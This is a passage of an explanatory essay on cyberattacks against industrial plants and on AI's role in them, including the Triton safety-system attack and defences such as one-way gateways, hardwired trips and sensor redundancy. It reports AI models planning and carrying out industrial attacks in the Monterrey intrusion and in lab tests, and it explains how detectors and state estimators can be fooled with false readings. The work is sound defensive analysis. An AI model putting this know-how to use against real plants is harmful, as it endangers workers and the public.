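Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, citing the security firm Profero, describes an attack on two refrigeration systems at an Israeli food plant. Engineers arrived in May 2026 because the cold rooms were warming up, and found that an intruder had reprogrammed both systems. They had expected a mechanical failure. On the older system, the intruder had changed set points, protection thresholds and alarm limits, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the intruder had erased the controller's configuration and locked open the valves that hold the gas pressure. Relief valves vented carbon dioxide into the atmosphere, and the attack destroyed three compressors. The engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel before they could rebuild the configuration.

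Relief valves are usually mechanical and open under pressure alone, so an intruder who can change every threshold in the controller still cannot change the pressure at which the valves open. The compressors apparently had no comparable protection, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded them, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*.

ZionSiphon is malware designed to raise chlorine levels and maximise flow and pressure at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The security company Darktrace found that an error in the malware's target check makes it delete itself before it can do either. Darktrace thought a working version could have done real damage. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* disputes this and describes the malware as a poor attempt to generate industrial malware with a language model. Dragos' analysts found that the code was broken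 and showed little to no knowledge of desalination or industrial protocols.

Cyberattacks with physical consequences are still uncommon. The security vendor Waterfall Security Solutions counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. TechTarget defines them only as cyberattacks "with physical impact", which could cover both a factory that stops because its office computers are down and a plant with wrecked compressors. If Waterfall counts both, attacks that manipulate machinery are rarer still. More attacks have followed in 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026) mentions pressure loss and flooding at water utilities in at least seven US states within six months, and a British gas-turbine plant that was offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed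 those incidents to AI.

### Is know-how the missing ingredient?

A common explanation for the low number of destructive attacks is that most attackers do not understand the plants they break into. Help Net Security argues this based on Kaspersky ICS CERT's second-quarter review of about forty attacks. Sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but an attacker needs to understand refrigeration engineering to know which valve positions will send liquid into a compressor, and that this will destroy it. AI models can explain industrial equipment to people who have never worked with it, so on this view they should make destructive attacks more common.

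Attackers seem to have ample access to industrial controllers. Between September and November 2025, the network company Cato Networks saw more than 235,000 automated read requests aimed at industrial devices on 14,426 internet addresses. All the attempts to write to the devices came from a single machine.

But low numbers alone do not show that a lack of know-how is holding attackers back. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 intruders a year can write to a control network, 5% of them want to wreck something, 10% of those know how, and the plant's protection stops half the attempts. That gives 2.5 wrecked plants a year, and if AI gave every intruder the knowledge, the number would rise to 25. If only 1% wanted to wreck something and half of those knew how, the result would still be 2.5, but AI could at most double it. Motive may well be as rare as in the second case. Forrester analyst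 Paddy Harrington told TechTarget that criminal groups want money and that hurting people is bad for business. TechTarget adds that states are probably wary of retaliation.

The contrast between the food plant and ZionSiphon is weaker evidence than it looks. ZionSiphon failed because of a programming error in its targeting check. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* says the malware's developers understood how to disrupt water treatment, since they targeted chlorine dosing and reverse-osmosis pressure, but it found no working code to control either. If Dragos is right that a language model wrote much of ZionSiphon, the developers failed even with AI help.

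Attackers can also do harm with little knowledge. Stopping the controllers at the Polish heat plant shut down a turbine, which takes much less engineering than destroying one. *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Attacks*, a joint government advisory, describes groups with modest skills that log in to poorly secured remote screens and have sometimes caused physical damage. In September 2025 one such group got into a decoy water plant set up by the security company Forescout and tampered with the process through the operator screen. Operator screens label the pumps and tanks and show their normal values, which gives an intruder some of the knowledge he lacks.

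Lack of know-how probably limits deliberate destruction more than disruption. Know-how should matter most to an attacker who wants to hurt people at a plant with a separate safety system, because the attacker has to understand both that system and the industrial process. The attackers behind Triton, malware for safety controllers, attempted such an attack in 2017.

### The Monterrey water utility

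The best-documented use of AI in a real attack of this kind took place in January 2026, when an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility for Mexico's Monterrey area. The intrusion was part of a campaign against Mexican government organisations. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan it and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the data collected. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by the models. One script ran to 17,000 lines, and Claude kept revising it as parts of it failed.

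The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment. While mapping the office network, Claude found a gateway to the utility's control systems, identified it and rated it a valuable target. It then researched the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and ran a large automated login attempt. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

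Claude therefore identified an industrial target that the attacker had not been looking for, within hours of his gaining access. Recognising a target is useful to an attacker, but it requires different knowledge from refrigeration engineering. The intrusion ended before anyone needed to know what would damage a pumping station, so the case does not show whether a model could have supplied that knowledge. Dragos concluded that current models add no new industrial attack techniques but greatly reduce the time and skill needed for known ones.

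### Tests of AI models as attackers

Frenos, an industrial security company, tested how well 10 AI models could plan attacks on water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports success rates of 89.5% to 92.9% for the three best models and 36.2% for the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The plans relied on supplied information and simulated environments. Some left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker would not have. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, relaying Axios, reports full success rates of 17.9% to 31.9% for the same three models. These lower figures are probably a better guide to whether a plan would work from start to finish.

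The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested seven models released before March 2026 on simulated attacks against company networks. According to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a wiki page that summarises the results, the best model completed about 15.6 of 32 steps on average, and each attempt cost about £65. Models had completed one-sixth as many steps 18 months earlier. These figures are second-hand and cover only office networks, where an attack on a plant often starts.

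Forescout researchers asked Claude to adapt their working attack on one model of controller to a similar model, without source code. Claude succeeded, but only with an expert steering it away from dead ends. The final stage took eight and a half hours and cost $535.74 in fees. When the researchers asked for a more capable version, Claude's code permanently disabled the controller. Forescout accepts that the same expert might have done the initial adaptation faster and more cheaply alone. The study reached the general press in September 2026 through articles such as *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

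A security executive quoted in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) puts the cost of working out a one-off attack at "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". Forescout's single task cost nearly 180 times as much in fees alone. However, that task was probably harder than the one the executive had in mind, and the cost of such work is likely to fall.

The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published the most realistic of these tests on 6 October 2026. Its laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory, with real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm on a network divided into zones. The models received the network's address ranges and general directions, but no technical documents. They met all eight objectives. One model began operating in the control zone little more than 16 minutes after breaking through the outer defences. Another found the robotic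 arm, gained administrator rights and moved it. One gateway had open connections to 14 devices, including every controller the models had identified, so a single foothold was enough to send commands to the controllers and falsify the operators' screens at the same time.

InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) notes that people had to approve each exploit and each physical action. The findings are also preliminary. The models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so a better-configured plant would have been harder to attack, but many real plants are configured no better, as the Polish cases show. One model also found a possible way to take control of a protective relay, although taking over process control, as with the arm, is easier than defeating a separate safety system.

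### The defenders' side

Ordinary measures stopped or slowed attackers in several of these cases. Attackers did not break the passwords at the Monterrey utility or the firewall password at the smaller Polish heat plant, although at the plant the attacker already had another way in. At Polish substations where the operator's computer did not use the usual password, the attacker failed to log in and the computer survived. In Booz Allen's laboratory, firewalls and network segmentation slowed the models, and a local-control setting blocked one attempt to start a motor remotely. The models often found another method, but delays give anyone monitoring the system more time to respond.

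Often nobody is monitoring the control network, or the people monitoring it can't tell what they are seeing. In the SANS survey, only 18% of respondents were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack. Dragos argues that firewalls, patches and passwords are no longer enough without monitoring inside the control network. Dragos sells such monitoring, but the attack on the smaller Polish heat plant supports its argument, because the attacker explored the plant's network for a week before stopping anything.

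Defenders can use the same models. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, a security services company, told Alspach that some industrial systems may have only 12 examples in the world, too few to justify a dedicated security product. He said AI makes it practical to write protections for those 12, which could especially help small utilities. But the plant still has to install the protections, which may mean interrupting the process, while an attacker does not have to care whether his code damages the equipment.

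Sixteen minutes is too short for most plants to notice an intruder, call an engineer and decide what to disconnect. Against an attack that fast, people depend on protection that works even if nobody has noticed the intrusion, such as the vessel's pressure trip.

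## Independence: keeping the safety system out of the attacker's reach

The vessel's trip protects people only if an intruder cannot change it. Engineers usually defend this first premise of the argument by pointing out that the safety system is independent of process control.

In reliability calculations, two devices are independent if the failure of one does not make a failure of the other more likely. Protection against an attacker requires a stricter definition, under which a safety system is independent only if nothing the attacker can do from the control side changes how it behaves. Even if a safety trip has its own valves, transmitters and maintenance crew, an attacker could reprogram it through a single network cable.

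If one in 100 intruders who take over the vessel's process control can also alter the trip, the trip fails against about one intruder in 89, even though its hardware fails only once in 777 demands. Hardware faults would become the larger concern only if fewer than about one in 777 of these intruders could alter the trip.

### Four kinds of independence

A safety system can be separate from process control in four ways, and each has typical gaps:

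| Kind | What the vessel's trip would have | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Its own controller, transmitters and valves | A transmitter or valve that both systems use |
| Network | No connection through which the control network can write to it | A link that somebody adds to show trip readings on the operators' screens |
| Software and tools | Its own programming software on its own computer | One laptop that programs both systems |
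| People and passwords | Its own accounts, keys and authorised staff | One administrator password that works everywhere |

A plant can easily have one kind of separation and lack another. For example, a dedicated safety controller may still share a network with the rest of the plant. If the owner moves the controller to its own network but still programs it from the laptop used for ordinary controllers, malware can reach it through the laptop. An attacker needs only one gap, so the plant needs all four kinds of separation.

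### The Triton attack

In 2017 attackers put malware known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It was the first publicly known attack on a safety system. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, report that the attackers were in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. By then they also had access to process control and could have shut the plant down from there. According to Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems*, FireEye, the security company that investigated, thought they went on to the safety system to do as much damage as possible. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

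The plant had separate safety hardware but no separate network for it. Its Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, did only safety work, and each had three processors that ran the same logic and voted on the result. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that many owners connect safety controllers to the control network to save wiring and to let operators see the safety system's readings on their ordinary screens. This connection also lets an attacker on the control network attack the safety controller directly.

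According to FireEye's account in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017), the Triton attackers gained remote access to the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, found in *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017) that the controllers' programming protocol required no authentication. Owners could restrict programming to certain network addresses, but an intruder on the engineers' workstation already had a permitted address.

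The remaining physical barrier was each controller's key switch, which works much like the mode switch on the Rockwell controllers. Dragos found that the plant had left the key at "program" during normal operation. If it had been set to "run", the controllers would have rejected the attackers' program.

The switch is a weaker defence than this suggests. ICS-CERT notes that many plants have to reprogram their safety systems fairly often, so the key cannot always stay at "run". Attackers who have already spent a year in a company's network can probably wait for somebody to turn it. Once installed, the malware also worked whatever the key's position, which Chemical Facility Security News (2018) considered perhaps its most important feature. The key probably had no effect because the switch relies on the controller's firmware, its built-in software, to refuse new programs, and the malware altered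 that firmware. The permanent copy was on a chip that nobody could rewrite, but the controller ran from a second copy in working memory, which the attackers changed.

Dragos initially wrote that the attackers had used no software vulnerability, but it had not received all of the malware's files. Jeffries and colleagues describe a previously unknown flaw in the firmware that gave the malware full privileges. Schneider fixed the flaw in June 2018. The attackers could use it only after loading a program, which the network connection and the key position already allowed.

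The attack failed because of the attackers' own mistakes. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they used the malware in June 2017 and again in August, when its bugs caused an anomaly that several controllers detected. The controllers went to their safe state and the plant shut down. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites FireEye's finding that a check of the program code between redundant processors had failed. A version without the bugs could have changed all the processors identically and might well have passed that check.

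The specialists who supported the safety system did not at first recognise its failures as an attack, and the plant called in security experts only after the failures recurred. After the August shutdown, the attackers got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

Premise 1 was false at this plant, even though the controllers' fail-safe design shut it down. That design worked because the malware was faulty. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019), in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*, confirmed that the same attacker had broken into a second facility. According to CERT-EU (2019), the security team of the EU institutions, the attacker spent almost a year in that facility's networks before reaching the safety engineers' workstation.

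Still, Triton does not show that the premise has to be false. The attackers depended on a network connection, a workstation they could reach from outside and a key in the wrong position, and the owner could have removed each of these. To hurt anyone, they would also have had to disturb the process while the safety system was disabled, because, as ICS-CERT points out, disabling a safety system does not make a properly running process misbehave. Dragos adds that an attacker would have to find a point in the process where no physical safeguard would limit the damage, and thought he probably could not learn this through network espionage alone.

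### Zones, gateways and keys

Under IEC 62443, owners group equipment with similar security needs into zones and define the connections between them, called conduits. The zone boundary blocks all traffic except what the owner has listed for a conduit. The vessel's trip would be in its own safety zone.

A common boundary for such a zone is a firewall that can parse industrial protocols and passes only read requests. Operators can then see the trip's pressure reading, but nobody on the control network can change its outputs or its program. Dragos recommends putting the safety engineers' workstation on the protected side as well. The engineers then have to walk to it to make a change, but this is a minor inconvenience because safety programs change much less often than ordinary control programs. The firewall is still a weakness because it is itself a computer, and a flaw or a careless rule can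 reopen the path from the control network.

A one-way gateway, or data diode, removes this weakness by using hardware that lets data flow only out of the safety system. It typically has a light source on the safety side, a light detector on the other side and nothing that could send a signal back, so a wrong setting cannot reverse the flow. The FBI recommends such gateways wherever other applications need data from a safety system. Because the receiver cannot request lost readings, the sender may have to send every reading more than once. A gateway also does not protect against attacks through the laptops and USB drives that bring program updates into the zone.

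Physical write-protection partly closes that gap. The FBI advises owners to audit the keys regularly and to display an alarm on operators' screens whenever a safety controller is set to "program". A switch that electrically disconnects the memory's write line would be stronger than one that relies on firmware, because software could not override it. But protecting the stored copy is not enough if the controller runs from another copy, as the Triton case shows.

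CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published on 29 April with the FBI and three US government departments, assumes that the attacker is already inside. Under "zero trust", no device or account gets access merely because of where it is on the network, and the system keeps checking identity and context. The agencies recommend separating control systems from safety systems on the plant's network. They also advise owners against buying equipment whose security depends only on segmentation or an "air gap" (no network connection), because people bridge air gaps and write segmentation rules that are too permissive. Office and plant should have separate account directories, so that a stolen office password does not work in the plant.

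Strict access checks can be dangerous if they lock out an operator during an emergency. CISA calls emergency access non-negotiable and suggests special accounts that are short-lived and closely audited. Dragos found that projects for Triton-era safety controllers typically contained two built-in accounts that the owner could not control. These accounts guaranteed access in an emergency, but a moderately skilled analyst could find them and use them to get in. Newer Triconex models have no such accounts and use digital certificates to authenticate whoever programs them. ICS-CERT considered the certificates a stopgap at best, because they are stored on the programming workstation, where an intruder could also use them.

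### Data out, commands in

In December 2025, CISA and its partners advised plants to push data out to an AI system without giving that system persistent access to the plant. On the vessel, a server in the plant could send pressures and temperatures to an outside computer every minute, and the model would work on that copy. An attacker who took over the model would learn about the process but would have no connection through which to change it.

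This works well for a model that advises people or detects anomalies, but it cannot work fully for the vessel's optimiser, because its set points have to reach the controllers. The owner could either run the optimiser inside the plant's control zone or open a narrow return path. For the first option, CISA suggests asking vendors whether their products can work on site without continuous internet access. In either case the path should end at process control, and the trip should accept no input from the model.

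The agencies also want any process that uses AI to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. This matters for security because an owner whose plant cannot run without its AI model will hesitate to cut the connection during an attack.

### Protection without a program

The measures so far all protect programmable devices. A remote attacker cannot alter a safeguard that has no program, such as the relief valves at the Israeli food plant. The vessel's trip could be hardwired, with a mechanical pressure switch in the circuit that holds the feed valve open and keeps the heater on. At 17.5 bar the switch would break the circuit, a spring would close the valve and the heater would lose power. To raise the limit to 25 bar, somebody would have to adjust the switch by hand at the vessel.

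Jeffries and colleagues note that safety systems built from relays are at lower risk of cyberattack. However, unlike modern controllers, relays do not report their own faults, and changing their logic requires rewiring.

A relief valve doesn't need electricity. A spring might hold the valve on a vessel shut until the pressure reaches 20 bar. If we assume the valve fails once in 100 demands, an intruder who controls both the model and the trip would still push the pressure beyond what the vessel can take in only 1 of 100 attempts.

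That result depends on conditions that are easy to overlook. The relief valve must be large enough for the highest feed and heating rates the intruder can command, not just the highest in normal operation. There must be no remotely operated valve between it and the vessel. The discharge also needs somewhere to go, and if it is toxic, it may have to pass through a treatment unit that has its own programmable controller. Finally, the relief valve does not help if the heater has weakened the steel so much that the vessel bursts below 20 bar.

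Some physical protection limits the harm instead of preventing the event. Jeffries and colleagues mention building dikes to contain spilled material and placing hazardous equipment far from people.

### Is zoning enough once AI arrives?

Some specialists think that existing practice covers models built into control equipment. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that owners who follow the ISA/IEC 62443 standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". A zone boundary blocks whatever the owner has not explicitly allowed, so it will block a model that tries to contact its vendor, even if nobody knew the device contained one. Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT* notes that ISA also published a paper in 2024 on reaching zero-trust goals with the existing standards.

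Others expect AI to weaken the separation. Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty told Food Engineering that control systems were not originally designed for modern AI components or outside integrations, and that many AI-related breaches come from wrongly set permissions and unmanaged software interfaces. A 2025 IBM study gives this some support, finding that 13% of the organisations surveyed had reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. However, these breaches took place in business systems, so they are weak evidence of how often the same thing happens in plants.

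Reynolds and Tufts disagree less than they seem to. Reynolds' claim holds if the owner refuses the outside connection, but if the vendor's model needs that connection to work, the owner must choose between the rule and the product they paid for. Dragos observed in 2017, before AI was an issue here, that convenience often left safety systems more connected than their operators realised. Some respondents in the SANS survey were similarly unsure what their AI deployments could do. Zoning can therefore keep an embedded model away from the trip, but most owners are unlikely to maintain the boundary for decades.

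Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre, starts from this doubt. Its method, consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get in. An organisation first picks the few outcomes it could not accept. It then maps the equipment, people and information involved in each outcome, works out how an attacker would cause it, and changes the design so that the outcome becomes impossible or much less harmful.

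The outcome for the vessel would be a burst. The analysis would cover the model, the set points, the feed, the heater, the trip and the laptop that programs the trip. One remedy is the relief valve. Another is a heater too weak to heat the vessel to a dangerous temperature even at full power, which would also keep the steel from softening.

This kind of protection still needs inspection, but it does not depend on anyone keeping firewall rules correct. It seems the best of the three approaches for preventing deaths, wherever a physical remedy is available at an acceptable cost. It is far too expensive to apply to everything an attacker might do, so the plant would still need zones for the rest.

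### One product for control and safety

The same disagreement comes up when owners buy controllers. Rockwell Automation's *Logix SIS* describes a system in which the controllers that run SIL 2 or SIL 3 safety functions also run standard tasks. A SIL 3 function needs two controllers working together. If they lose redundancy, the first controller continues alone at SIL 2, and the standard tasks keep running.

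A combined product saves money, wiring and training, and operators get the safety system's data without an extra connection that somebody could misconfigure. Its supporters can also cite Triton, where a dedicated safety controller did not help because the network and the workstation were open.

Opponents reply that combining control and safety in one product can remove several kinds of independence at once. The two functions share hardware, usually a network connection and programming tools, and often engineers and passwords. Inside the controller, they are separated at least partly by software, so a flaw in that software could expose both. The SIL rating does not rule out such a flaw, and a second identical controller would probably have it too.

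For hazards that can kill, the opponents of combined controllers have the better case. Unlike an owner with one combined controller, an owner with two separate controllers can install a one-way gateway between them, even years later, after an incident like Triton or a new warning. But the choice of controller matters much less if the vessel also has a relief valve and a hardwired trip.

### The mobile machine

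The mobile machine can have most of the separations in the table. The camera unit can have its own processor and its own wire to the brakes, and it can report its status to the drive controller over a one-way link. The brakes can use a spring to engage and electric power to release, so a cut wire stops the machine. An intruder in the drive controller could not then prevent the stop, as the narrowed premise 1 requires for this machine.

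No mechanical device recognises a person several metres away, however, so there is no equivalent of the relief valve. The closest is a pressure-sensitive bumper that cuts power to the drive on contact. If the machine brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1 metre to stop from its normal speed of 2 metres per second. A bumper that compresses by 20 centimetres could stop it in time only from about 0.9 metres per second, even with no delay. The owner could limit the machine to that speed with a mechanical governor, but this would cut its normal speed by more than half. A fence would protect people at any speed, but the machine is useful partly because it can work where people walk.

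The camera unit also needs an entry point for updates, since its maker will want to improve the model. The owner can keep the unit off the network and have a technician install each update with a key, much as an engineer would reprogram the vessel's trip. The trip's program is short enough for the engineer to read before turning the key, but the technician cannot tell from the model's millions of parameters what the model will do when a person steps into the path.

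## False measurements: safety functions that are fed wrong data

Key switches and one-way gateways protect the trip's program, but they don't ensure that the trip receives correct readings. The argument's second premise is that the safety function's measurements are true, so those measurements need separate defences.

### Broken sensors, falsified signals and falsified screens

A broken transmitter may stick at its last value, drift, or send a value outside its range. Engineers can estimate how often this happens. A second transmitter usually reveals the fault, because two independent devices rarely fail in the same way at the same time.

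An attacker can falsify a signal with a plausible value and change the second transmitter's reading to match. The attacker might alter a transmitter's settings, the message on its way to the trip, or the conditions at the sensor. If the false reading is too high, the trip acts early and the owner loses production, but if it is too low, the trip acts late or not at all.

Attackers falsified operators' screens in the 2026 campaign against US controllers. A trip that takes its reading straight from a transmitter would still act at 17.5 bar, because a false screen misleads only the people who look at it. The danger is greater where protection depends on an operator responding to an alarm, since a false screen then has the same effect as a false measurement.

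### Errors that a consistency check cannot detect

A common defence is to check whether the readings are consistent with one another. Power grids rely on this heavily because their control centres have more meter readings than unknown quantities and can use the surplus to find bad meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker can defeat the check completely.

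The model for the readings is z = Hx + e, where z is the list of readings and x is the list of unknown quantities, called the state. H is a table of numbers that gives the effect of each unknown on each reading, and e is the meters' ordinary error. The control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, and then the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that the estimate does not explain. If the residual is larger than a threshold, the control centre assumes that some readings are bad.

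Suppose the attacker adds a list of errors, a, to the readings. If a = Hc for some list c, the errors are exactly what the meters would show if the state had really changed by c. The best estimate therefore moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

This is the same as the old residual, so readings that passed the check before the attack will still pass it. The proof holds for c of any size.

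Two transmitters on the vessel are enough to show the effect. Both measure the same pressure, so the estimate is their average. Suppose they read 15.1 and 14.9 bar, each 0.1 bar from their average. If an attacker raises the first reading by 2 bar, the readings become 17.1 and 14.9 bar, each 1.1 bar from their new average of 16 bar, which would exceed any reasonable threshold. If the attacker raises both by 2 bar, the readings become 17.1 and 16.9 bar, each still only 0.1 bar from their new average of 17 bar.

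Lowering both readings by 2 bar is just as invisible and more dangerous, because the trip would not act until the true pressure reached 19.5 bar. If the attacker lowered them by 3 bar, the vessel would exceed its rated pressure before the trip acted.

In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker usually needed to falsify only 10 of them to put a chosen error into one state variable. However, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) describe practical obstacles in a longer article with the same title. The attacker has to know the grid's current configuration, which changes often with maintenance and outages, and many of the meters are in protected substations. The algebra also relies on a simplified linear model of the grid, and experienced operators may notice something is wrong.

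Some of these obstacles are much smaller at the vessel. Anyone who knows that two transmitters measure the same pressure knows H, and maintenance does not change H. The attacker's main remaining difficulty is getting access to both signals.

### How many false readings a plant can outvote

If an attacker can falsify q of several identical sensors, the others can outvote them only if there are at least 2q + 1 sensors in total. Suppose the vessel has four pressure transmitters and the attacker can falsify two. If two read 15 bar and two read 19 bar, either pair could be false, and no calculation can show which. With a fifth transmitter, the three true readings would outnumber the two false ones.

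Real plants measure many different quantities that affect one another over time. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, derived the general condition for linear systems. A plant's true state can be determined despite q falsified sensors only if any two different states would eventually produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Otherwise, some pair of states differs on 2q sensors or fewer, and an attacker can falsify half of those sensors so that the readings fit both states equally well. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) gives the equivalent condition that the readings must still determine the state after any 2q sensors are removed.

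The falsified sensors must therefore always be fewer than half. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems, in the mathematical sense of "almost all", reach this maximum. A real plant may well be an exception, because a transmitter on one vessel may provide no information about the pressure in another. Checking a particular plant is difficult because the straightforward method may have to test every subset of sensors, or about a trillion subsets for 40 sensors. The result also assumes that the attacker keeps falsifying the same sensors throughout, which is reasonable if taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state.

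Detecting an attack requires fewer sensors than correcting it. According to *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025), any attack on k sensors can be detected if the readings still determine the state after any k sensors are removed. So if the sensors are identical, one correct sensor is enough to reveal a disagreement.

This helps a trip more than it helps process control. Regulating the pressure requires knowing what it is, but a trip only has to shut the process down or leave it running. If the pressure could be 15 or 19 bar, closing the feed and cutting the heat is safe in both cases. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, develop this idea for cases where too many sensors give false readings for the state to be recovered. They calculate every state consistent with the readings and look for an action that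 is safe in all of them. Such an action may not exist, particularly for a vehicle that cannot simply stop.

The cost of acting on any disagreement is that the attacker can shut the plant down more easily. The table shows this for several common trip rules:

| Rule for tripping | Readings he must falsify to prevent a trip | Readings he must falsify to cause one |
|---|---|---|
| The only transmitter is high | 1 | 1 |
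| Either of two is high | 2 | 1 |
| Both of two are high | 1 | 2 |
| Any two of three are high | 2 | 2 |
| Any one of three is high | 3 | 1 |

The number of transmitters an attacker must falsify to block a trip and the number needed to cause a false trip always add up to one more than the total number of transmitters. An owner can therefore make it harder to block a trip, which is the dangerous attack, without buying anything, but only by making it easier to cause a false trip, which is the costly one. For a hazard that can kill, accepting more false trips is usually worthwhile, unless they become so frequent that the owner bypasses the trip.

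### Attacks below the alarm threshold

An attacker can send slightly inconsistent false readings without raising an alarm by keeping the disagreement just below the alarm threshold and letting the error build up. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) studies an attacker who knows the plant's model, its detection test and the threshold. Detection rates can't be used to compare defences against this attacker, because he adapts to each one and is never detected. The paper instead compares how far he can push the process in a given time with the average time between false alarms.

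In most of the earlier work reviewed, the detector raised an alarm only when a single reading differed too much from its predicted value. A cumulative test adds up the differences, subtracting a small allowance for noise from each, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

On the vessel, suppose a computer predicts each minute's pressure from the previous reading and the commands to the feed and heater. If the alarm goes off when one reading differs from its prediction by more than 0.1 bar, an attacker can add 0.1 bar of error every minute. After 25 minutes the reading is wrong by 2.5 bar, which is the whole margin between the trip point and the rated pressure. A cumulative test with an allowance of 0.01 bar and a limit of 0.1 bar lets him use up the limit once, and after that he can add only 0.01 bar a minute. He now needs about four hours. (The figures are invented, and a fair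 comparison would also give both tests the same rate of false alarms.)

Urbina and colleagues compared the single-reading and cumulative tests in a room-sized water treatment plant. One tank's inlet closes when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so an attacker has to hide a 0.3-metre rise to make it overflow. They ran 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each. The single-reading test prevented an overflow only with a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented overflows with a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

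That is still more than eight false alarms a day for one tank. An operator might tolerate that many, but it is too many if each one triggers an automatic shutdown. At another stage of the plant, the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage the equipment. He needed more than five minutes against the most detailed model of the process and less than three against the simpler ones. Given enough time, he succeeded against all of them.

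Falsified sensor readings also proved harder to deal with than falsified commands. In simulations of a power grid, a controller that responds to accumulated error brought the frequency back to normal when an attacker changed the commands to the actuators but the frequency readings stayed true. This did not work when the readings were false, presumably because the controller was then correcting towards the wrong value. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can do anything to the process while the readings match the predictions exactly.

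Detection of this kind can therefore slow an attacker down and limit the damage, but it cannot make premise 2 true. (A detector that has learned its model from data may also be open to inputs shaped to mislead it.)

The trip still works if the error in its reading is smaller than its margin. Suppose it acts on one transmitter's reading but also shuts the plant down if that reading differs from a second transmitter's by more than 0.5 bar. An attacker who can falsify only the first reading can then delay the trip to 18 bar at most, which leaves 2 bar for any further pressure rise after the heat is off.

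### Reserved sensors and different kinds of sensor

The simplest defence is to give the safety system its own transmitters, wired directly to its own logic. This works only if the attacker cannot reach those transmitters by another route, such as a shared calibration laptop.

A few protected sensors can be more useful than many exposed ones. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a preprint about mobile phone networks, considers an attacker who can reach some measurements but not others. If the protected measurements are enough to determine the system's state, false values in all the others cannot mislead it. In one modelled network, protecting three measurements raised the number of falsified measurements the system could tolerate from two to six.

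Al-Eryani also shows that a safety monitor may need less information than the general condition requires, because it only has to determine which side of the safety limit the system is on. In the same network, this raised the tolerable number from one to two for one safety limit and to three for another. The vessel's trip likewise only has to determine whether the pressure is above 17.5 bar, so the composition of the feed doesn't matter unless it affects the answer.

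False readings are harder to keep consistent when the sensors measure different physical quantities. If the vessel contained only boiling water and steam, its temperature would be about 198 °C at an absolute pressure of 15 bar and about 210 °C at 19 bar. An attacker who held the pressure reading at 15 bar while the actual pressure rose to 19 would also have to lower the temperature reading by 12 degrees, and keep the two readings consistent as conditions changed. But this defence assumes that the attacker cannot alter both signals. If they pass through the same network device, an attacker who controls it can use a table of steam properties to choose matching values. The comparison also becomes less reliable if other gases get into the vessel, because the pressure no longer depends on the temperature alone.

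### Authenticated signals and test signals

A keyed authentication code protects a reading in transit, but it does not verify that the reading was right when the transmitter sent it. If somebody closes the small valve between the vessel and its transmitter, the transmitter keeps measuring the trapped pressure correctly and sends it with a valid code, whatever happens in the vessel. Al-Eryani makes the same point about phones, which can accurately report poor conditions that an attacker has created.

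Another method tests whether the readings respond to the process at all. The controller adds small, secret random changes to its commands. On the vessel, it might vary the heating slightly, and the pressure should then vary in a matching pattern. This method, called dynamic watermarking, is especially useful against an attacker who replays normal readings while interfering with the process. *DynaMark* (2025), which applies it to industrial machine tools, shows that a well-chosen replay is statistically indistinguishable from normal operation without these random changes. Adding them can reveal the replay because the recorded readings contain the wrong pattern.

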